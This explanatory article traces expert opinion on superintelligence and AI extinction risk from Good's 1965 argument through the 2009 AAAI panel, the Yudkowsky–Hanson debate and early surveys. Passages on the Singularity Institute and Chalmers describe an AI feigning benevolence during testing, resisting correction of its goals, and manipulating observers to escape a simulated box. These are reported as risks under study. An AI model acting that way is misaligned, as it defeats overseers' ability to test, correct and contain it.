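# How expert opinion on superintelligence and AI existential risk has changed since the late 2000s

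## What are experts asked about superintelligence and existential risk?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can build it, how soon, and whether it could cause human extinction. Their answers have changed a good deal since the late 2000s. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that machines would ever set off runaway growth in intelligence. By 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies were asking for the means to slow AI development. Tracing that change takes care because people who seem to disagree have often answered different questions.

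Superintelligence has no agreed threshold. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including original scientific work, wisdom and skill with people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, set a lower bar when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its definition, given by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, was AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of such tasks would meet the institute's definition but fall well short of Bostrom's.

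### Good's argument

Much of the debate starts from a passage by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
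3. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the argument more formally. He argued that human-level AI will arrive before long, that AI smarter than any human will follow soon after, and that AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. Each premise has the condition that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so a person can accept the argument without expecting any of this in their own lifetime. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems,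 which Chalmers granted might be questionable.

The third step is the most open to doubt. A machine may be better than people at designing machines and still find each improvement harder than the last. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, a first gain of 10 points could never lead to a total gain of more than 20. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) acknowledged these diminishing returns but still expected fast improvement, partly because by the time anyone wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

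Survey writers have had to turn these ideas into questions that respondents can answer with a number. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI systems did nearly all research and development. Somebody could accept this claim about the pace of technology while doubting that machine intelligence would increase without limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* instead asked for forecasts about the mechanism, which is the growing use of AI in AI research.

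### Deep learning and large language models

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", and current AI does run on artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. In deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, a training program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, many millions of times. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to deep learning within a few years. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020 came OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model, which is a network that learns to predict the next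 piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model, to the public in November 2022. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ChatGPT led many people to bring their forecasts forward.

### What counts as human-level AI

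In most surveys, experts forecast when some form of human-level AI will arrive, rather than when superintelligence will. Human-level AI is loosely called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but a forecast needs a more exact threshold. The AI Impacts surveys, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, used two thresholds, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey of experts, known as LEAP, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's threshold for AGI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses another.

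| Term | Used by | What machines must be able to do | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI Impacts surveys | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| AGI | LEAP | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | No |
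| AGI | Metaculus | Meet four conditions, one of which concerns robotics | Yes, in part |

In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two look like almost the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. It may be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the form of the reply. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment.

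LEAP asks for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's judgement. Answers to questions worded this way are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed the answers to another question of this type, and the institute revised the text after readers objected.

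Existential risk covers more than extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and reserved the term for dangers that are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of Bostrom's examples was a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Under this definition, a permanent loss of control over the future would count even if everybody survived, but a conventional world war or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would not, because humanity could eventually recover. The AI Impacts surveys kept the broad sense and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species",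 so a respondent who answers 10% may be thinking of a future in which humanity survives but is powerless.

### Four separate questions

Experts are asked whether superintelligence is possible, when it will come, how dangerous it would be, and what people should do about it. Writers on the subject often conflate these questions, but an answer to one settles less about the others than one might expect.

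In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted two parts of Good's 1965 passage that many later accounts leave out. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people today who share Good's beliefs that such a machine is possible and near, and that control might be a problem, want to slow down or stop. Good concluded instead that human survival depended on building the machine early.

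In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an early AI safety organisation, had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but they argued that a broad range of designs could lead to human extinction. They wanted research into AI with reliably benevolent motives and thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce. In the same year, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

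Good questionnaires keep the four separate. In one question, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then say how good or bad its effects would be, so their answers are conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, should put the overall chance of extinction from HLMI at only 5%. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists considered several harms under stated scenarios of AI progress, which helps show how much extra danger they see in fast progress. Keeping the four separate also matters for tracking change. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

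### Who the experts are

80,000 Hours concluded that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses", which seems about right. The largest group is AI researchers, those who publish at the main conferences. They understand the technology, and nobody selected them for their views about the future. But forecasting is a different skill, and few of them have practised it on this subject. Only 7.6% of those who answered a 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. They also have a stake in their field's reputation and funding, which might make some of them reluctant to endorse warnings of catastrophe.

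AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. They know the arguments about danger best, but they are also self-selected, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely take such jobs. Safety organisations also depend on others taking the danger seriously. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues openly states the institute's aim of reducing the risk and invites readers to join as co-authors and visiting fellows. A high average estimate of the risk among safety researchers therefore partly reflects who enters the field, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

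Staff and heads of AI companies see new systems months before anyone else. The heads also have to raise money, and forecasting astonishing progress helps them do it. 80,000 Hours judged them too optimistic historically but among the most accurate about recent progress, so discounting them entirely would be a mistake. Warnings from this group are harder to interpret. An employee who holds shares and calls for a slowdown is arguing against their own financial interest, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it.

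Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Their main professional interest is in being right. Most know less about AI than the other groups do, and they earned their records on questions that resolved fairly soon, so their skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. Economists and policy researchers know how technologies spread through firms and what governments can do about them, but they mostly rely on others to predict what machines will be able to do. Some also work for organisations with a policy position to defend. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. These categories overlap. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua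 Bengio, for example, are among the most eminent AI researchers and are also prominent campaigners.

### How anyone finds out what they think

In 2009, a small panel met, deliberated and published its conclusions. Members of a panel like this publish only what they are willing to put their names to, so a panel report usually shows little of how their opinions varied. A one-off survey records that variation. Grace and colleagues list earlier surveys of AI experts from 2009, 2011, 2012–13 and most years from 2016 to 2019, but these used different questions and different kinds of respondent, so treating their results as a trend is risky.

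Repeated surveys, such as those by AI Impacts, put the same questions to a new sample each time. Differences between rounds therefore reflect both people changing their minds and different people answering. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. Even so, a repeated survey cannot show how any individual's opinion changed.

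Tracking how individuals change their minds requires a panel, a fixed group that answers the same questions repeatedly. In 2025 and 2026, members of one such panel, LEAP, rated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% had raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% had lowered it by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown the small rise in the average but missed these individual changes in both directions. However, panel members drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

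The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. It offered rewards both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. However, forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) raised this objection themselves in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, noting that accuracy feedback is slow and that it is hard to find short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes.

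Signed statements are the most visible evidence of expert opinion but the least like a measurement. The superintelligence statement, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signers include AI researchers, but also actors, clergy and a retired admiral. They agree on a prohibition but may hold quite different views on when superintelligence will arrive. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. The views of famous individuals are hard to track over time too because, as FutureSearch observed, most make no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them.

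### Medians and means

The median, or middle answer, is a better guide to what a typical expert thinks than the mean, or average, but the mean reflects how worried the most worried experts are. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The median is 5%, while the mean is about 21%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert drops from 80% to 30%, the mean falls to about 11% and the median stays the same. If the middle expert instead goes from 5% to 15%, the median triples but the mean rises by only two points. Answers about AI risk tend to be skewed like those in this example, with high answers pulling the mean above the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

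A "timeline" in this field usually means the year by which the chance of some level of AI reaches 50%. To estimate it, Grace and colleagues took three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 date for HLMI is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the date the median respondent would have given.

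## What did researchers and commentators think around 2009?

Around 2009, few academic AI researchers wrote about superintelligence. Most people who wrote about it worked outside the field, and the two groups rarely met. The best record of the academics' opinions is a short report from one panel. The writers outside the field left essays, a long blog debate and a few very small surveys.

### The AAAI panel

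In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. According to the AAAI, the study's members were to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people could lose control of such machines. The AAAI's description of the task cites Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's "singularity", a popular name for the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict.

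Public interest in the subject seems to have been part of the motive for the panel. In their interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman wrote that some members saw a "perception of urgency" among non-experts. Their example was *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that was about to become a film.

The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars; Andrew Ng, who would soon help start Google's work on deep learning; and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science. Some members later signed public letters about the risks of AI.

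The members divided into three groups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, led the group on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe's group covered disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. But they also stressed that the biologists had met just after a moratorium on very fast-moving research, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

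Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the members about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Yet the members also agreed that researchers should look for better ways to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to reduce surprises. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to learn how likely its different versions were. This fits awkwardly with the advice on outreach, because a group that thinks a phenomenon still needs a definition is not well placed to reassure the public that it is unlikely.

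Much of the report deals with nearer problems, and this part has dated much less than the part on the long term. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studies its victims for a long time and then secretly acts against them. They discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake in medicine or weapons targeting, and how people might react to machines that appear to care about them. They also wanted systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty to users.

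The report contains no probabilities or dates, even though the AAAI had asked the members to consider timing. Horvitz and Selman also did not explain which step of Good's argument the members rejected. The only clear reason in the report is slow progress. Slow progress is real evidence about timing, since some researchers had been predicting human-level AI for half a century. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once a machine could do AI research, and it has almost no bearing on whether people could control that machine.

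Not all of the panel's members shared its overall view. In July 2009, McAllester, who led the panel's discussion of the intelligence explosion, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could come within a couple of decades. Fortnow (2009) recounted in *The Singularity* that McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers. Later, a computer would make a better version of itself, and that version would do the same. McAllester called this process, which is very like an intelligence explosion, "The AI Chain Reaction". Fortnow disagreed and thought that human self-awareness and reasoning would always be beyond machines.

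The chairs and six other members presented the findings on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The press took a different message from the study. The coverage listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes a *New York Times* article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and a *New Scientist* article about the worst that could happen. Fortnow, who knew several of the members, thought the *Times* article read a bit like bad science fiction.

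Critics complained that some people were missing from the panel and that its members had explained little. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from machine ethics, their own field, had been there. Horvitz and Selman's interim report was reprinted in 2012, with replies, in an academic book on the singularity, and the reprint still described the final report as not yet issued. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" over a breakthrough that had not come, and that dismissing human-level AI might prove a historic mistake. Arel named "deep machine learning", then a small speciality, as a promising approach. Vinge, in a friendlier reply, agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration were important and saw no need for anyone to "cry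 in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

The panel had one lasting effect on the study of the subject. Barbara Grosz, a member, later chaired the committee behind Stanford's long-running series of reports on AI, and traced that series back to Asilomar in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. But there was no rush to act in 2009. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that members had found warnings from outside the field "too alarmist".

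### The Singularity Institute's case

Many of those warnings came from the Singularity Institute, whose best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was self-taught and published mostly online. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that an AI might be indifferent to people, and they rejected stories of robot rebellion as firmly as the AAAI panel had. An AI with almost any goal could use more energy and materials, which people also need to live, so a superintelligent AI that pursued its goal efficiently might leave humanity with nothing. They added that such a system might imitate benevolence while it was still weak enough for people to destroy, which would make good behaviour during testing poor evidence of safety.

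They wanted a benevolent AI, which they called "Friendly AI", and it would have to keep its motives as it modified itself. They explained the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting Deep Blue can't establish that it will beat Kasparov, but it might show that the computer searches for winning positions. Similarly, they hoped that researchers could guarantee what an AI was trying to do, even without being able to guarantee the outcome. They also expected an AI's goals to be stable. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that made him want to. But the same reasoning implies that an AI with harmful goals would resist having them corrected.

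Choosing which goals to give an AI was a separate problem. Human values are complicated, and people cannot list them just by looking inward. Moral opinions also change, usually for the better in the institute's view, and an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn what people value by observing them, or act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

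The paper sets out its reasoning more explicitly than the panel's report does, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe either. Its argument relies heavily on the claim that many kinds of AI would come to maximise some goal. The main support for this claim was a theoretical paper by Steve Omohundro, and no AI of the time was capable enough to test it. Yudkowsky and colleagues also interpreted the state of the field differently from the panel. They listed better algorithms, more spending by industry, faster hardware and enormous datasets as advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. They thought the stakes were high enough that even the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades justified preparing for it.

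### How sudden would it be?

Even people who accepted Good's argument disagreed about how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project would probably pull far ahead of everyone else in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Readers called this a "hard takeoff", or "foom".

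Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement to an AI enables it to find *k* more of the same size, the total gain from one initial improvement is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10. If *k* is 1.1, it passes 1,000 within about fifty rounds. A small increase in an AI's research ability could therefore turn a long period of modest gains into an explosion. Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have broadly the same design, but humans went to the Moon. He took this as a sign that intelligence does not run into steeply diminishing returns near the human level.

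Hanson thought forecasts should rest on patterns that had already held in economic history. By his estimates, the world economy took about a thousand years to double in the farming era and takes around 15 years in the industrial era. If AI brought another jump of similar size, the economy might double every week to every month. But Hanson expected the growth to be spread across the world, because innovations tend to be small and numerous, and firms copy them, sell them or lose them to competitors. A project that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind those that traded. He also thought that much of what makes a mind capable is a large stock of detailed knowledge, which a clever new design does not supply.

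Yudkowsky answered that economic history only covers growth driven by human brains, which stayed much the same throughout, and that an AI able to redesign its own brain would break the pattern. Neither moved the other much on this central point, and it is hard to see how either could have, since Hanson's regularities come from very few transitions and nobody had measured *k*. The dispute matters for safety because, in Yudkowsky's view, everything would depend on the goals of the first superintelligence, and people would have one chance to choose them. In Hanson's view, many AI systems and people would share power, and laws and trade would still restrain them.

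### Kurzweil and Chalmers

Kurzweil was much better known to the public than either of them, and much more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. The forecast was based on the price of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades. Kurzweil estimated that imitating the brain's functions would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power around 2020. Software would follow as scientists scanned and understood the brain. Kurzweil discussed dangers but expected people to merge with their machines, so that the superintelligences of 2045 would in a sense be human.

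The Singularity Institute and Kurzweil both used the word "singularity", but the institute did not share his method. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster chips alone would not solve it. They also declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. To an outsider, all this could look like one movement. Horvitz and Selman discussed Kurzweil by name and treated the fear of machines escaping control mainly as a theme of novels and films.

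David Chalmers brought the subject into academic philosophy in 2010. He set out the premises of Good's argument and gave reasons for the first, that human-level AI is possible. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaved as a brain does would count as AI. Fortnow's remark about self-awareness is in effect a denial of this argument. Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, intelligent designers should be able to produce it too.

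Chalmers then argued that the route to human-level AI affects whether an intelligence explosion follows, a point that casual versions of the explosion argument miss. Going beyond human-level AI requires an "extendible" method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it more carefully doesn't yield a superintelligence. Copying a brain into a computer might not be extendible either, apart from running the copy faster.

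As a safety measure, Chalmers considered raising AI systems inside a simulated world and studying them before letting them out. But people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and an AI much cleverer than its observers might influence them even through what they observe. Chalmers offered no complete solution. He treated the intelligence explosion as a serious academic problem and set out premises that a critic could attack one at a time. Neither the panel's report nor Kurzweil's book had done this.

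### Little contact

Chalmers remarked that philosophers and AI researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the singularity and that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities. The AAAI panel, for example, had 25 members, none of them from the Singularity Institute, and included neither Kurzweil nor Hanson. Yudkowsky's readers missed the panel's interim report at first, and the reader who eventually found it could find nothing from the panel to justify its position.

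There were some exceptions. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2007. Shane Legg, who had a doctorate in machine intelligence and co-founded the company DeepMind in 2010, took the danger very seriously. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave in London on 31 October 2009 to 50 people at a meeting of a transhumanist group, whose members want to use technology to enhance human abilities. The talk ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Academics in other subjects could be curious too. The mathematician John Baez published a long interview with Yudkowsky. In the last part, *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez, 2011), he raised the possibility that people who attempt very hard projects, in AI as in physics, are unrealistically optimistic about succeeding.

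Both sides had understandable reasons to keep their distance. AI had twice lost funding and reputation after extravagant promises, so its researchers had learned to avoid talk of human-level machines. The Singularity Institute had few academic publications and a name that recalled Kurzweil's ideas. As a result, supporters rarely debated the best version of the argument with sceptics or with people who built AI systems.

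### The first small surveys

The first surveys from these years were almost all taken at meetings of people already interested in the subject. In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* programme at Oxford University held a conference on threats to civilisation. Participants could fill in an informal questionnaire with their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

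| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | not asked | 19% |

The AI row has an unusual shape. For nuclear war, the median chance of extinction was a tenth of the median chance of a billion deaths. For superintelligent AI the two were equal, which suggests that respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. (Separate medians can't prove this, because different people may have given the middle answers.)

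Sandberg and Bostrom cautioned readers against relying too heavily on the numbers. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a blank because they thought the chance was zero. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when a questionnaire splits it into many vivid parts. The report omits the number of respondents. Molecular nanotechnology weapons, which did not exist and still don't, tied with AI for first place, so the answers may reflect what this community was discussing in 2008 as much as the dangers themselves.

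In March 2009, a few weeks after Asilomar, a survey at the AGI-09 conference in Washington produced a very different picture of AI's prospects. The conference was for people trying to build general AI, a small minority of the field. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel questioned 21 participants for *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. The rest came mostly from companies and independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

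Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming superhuman. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of third-grade ability by 2030, of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of Nobel-quality science by 2045. Respondents disagreed about the order of these three. Some thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine would have to fake human irrationality and hide its superiority. Most also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year in funding would help much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that a typo changed this figure to $1 billion on some forms.

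Goertzel and colleagues also asked how likely a "negative-to-humanity outcome" would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four of the 21 respondents put the probability above 60% in every case. Others gave much lower figures, and the group disagreed about which developer would be most dangerous. So some of the people most eager to build general AI thought it would probably turn out badly. In *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel concluded that people should take seriously the prospect of human-level AI in the near term.

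The third survey took place on 16 January 2011 at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, again run by the Future of Humanity Institute. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of participants. It defines human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. AI Impacts later used the same abbreviation for a harder standard, which includes physical work and requires the machine to be better and cheaper than people.

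Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, respondents gave median dates of 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Individual 50% dates ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two of the 35 respondents implied that it would never happen. Respondents also divided their probability among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, and put most of it on the two extremes. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals thought both extremes were quite likely, so the pattern did not come from two opposed camps.

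The median respondent gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Watson won within a month. We can't judge how far to trust the same people about 2050 from one correct forecast made without much confidence.

### Who came to these meetings

People who expect human-level AI within their lifetimes have much more reason to attend a conference about it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2050, and 20 of them attend, along with 9 of the other 900. If everyone at the conference answered a survey honestly, 69% would say they expect human-level AI by 2050, compared with 10% of all 1,000 researchers.

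Nobody knows how strong this effect was, but it could have been large. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* concludes that the Oxford respondents probably expected AI sooner than comparable experts would. Only eight of the 35 worked in AI or robotics. Another eight worked in computer science or engineering, and six were philosophers. Their answers did not differ significantly by field, which suggests that shared interest in the subject mattered more than training, though groups of six or eight could reveal only very large differences. Sandberg (2011) wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular", and that the people who answer such surveys seem to think alike. An online commenter on the survey accused the Oxford institute of sampling from its "friends and associates".

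A poll from a different setting supports the suspicion. In 2006, researchers at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, estimated when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". They wrote that their own results broadly agreed with this poll and with a 2007 online survey by the futurist Bruce Klein. That is true of Klein's survey but generous for the AI@50 poll, where 82% of respondents put human-level AI beyond 2056 or ruled it out. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* also gives a late median, 2085, for a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts. The surveys' wording differed, and "every aspect" of human intelligence is a demanding standard, so the selection of respondents can't explain the whole gap.

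The medians from AGI-09 can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general, because of who attended. Even a perfectly representative sample of 21 or 35 people would be too small to measure that opinion precisely, whereas Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023. The conference forecasts could still be right, and the people who made them had at least thought about the question, which most AI researchers had not.

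### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the blog LessWrong, emailed experts outside these circles to ask what they thought. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his email, in which he explained that he was not a journalist and had no academic affiliation. The interviewees included leading computer scientists and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. They answered in writing in 2011 and 2012, and Kruel published their replies.

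AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers 37 interviewees. Among those who gave a full set of numbers, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most interviewees seem to have found extinction implausible.

| Source | Who gave dates | What a machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
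| AGI-09, 2009 | The same 21 | Do Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 conference participants | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | Those of 37 interviewees who gave full numbers | Roughly match humans, with wording that varied | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

Kruel's dates are the earliest for a 50% chance, which is surprising because he chose the group partly to get away from enthusiasts. This is probably partly because many of the more sceptical interviewees declined to give numbers. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher in knowledge representation, said he had no idea when human-level AI would come. David Plaisted, a computer science professor in North Carolina, said only that it always takes longer than people expect. Such replies can't be included in a median, so the median covers only the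 people willing to guess. Kruel also approached some researchers who specialised in general AI, and he revised the questions as the series went on.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, made his forecast about the jobs AI could do instead of about "human-level" AI. He gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He also gave a 50% chance that such a system would take only days to improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence, and a 90% chance that it would take less than five years. The AAAI panel doubted an intelligence explosion of about this kind. Yet Nilsson put the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01%, and was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons.

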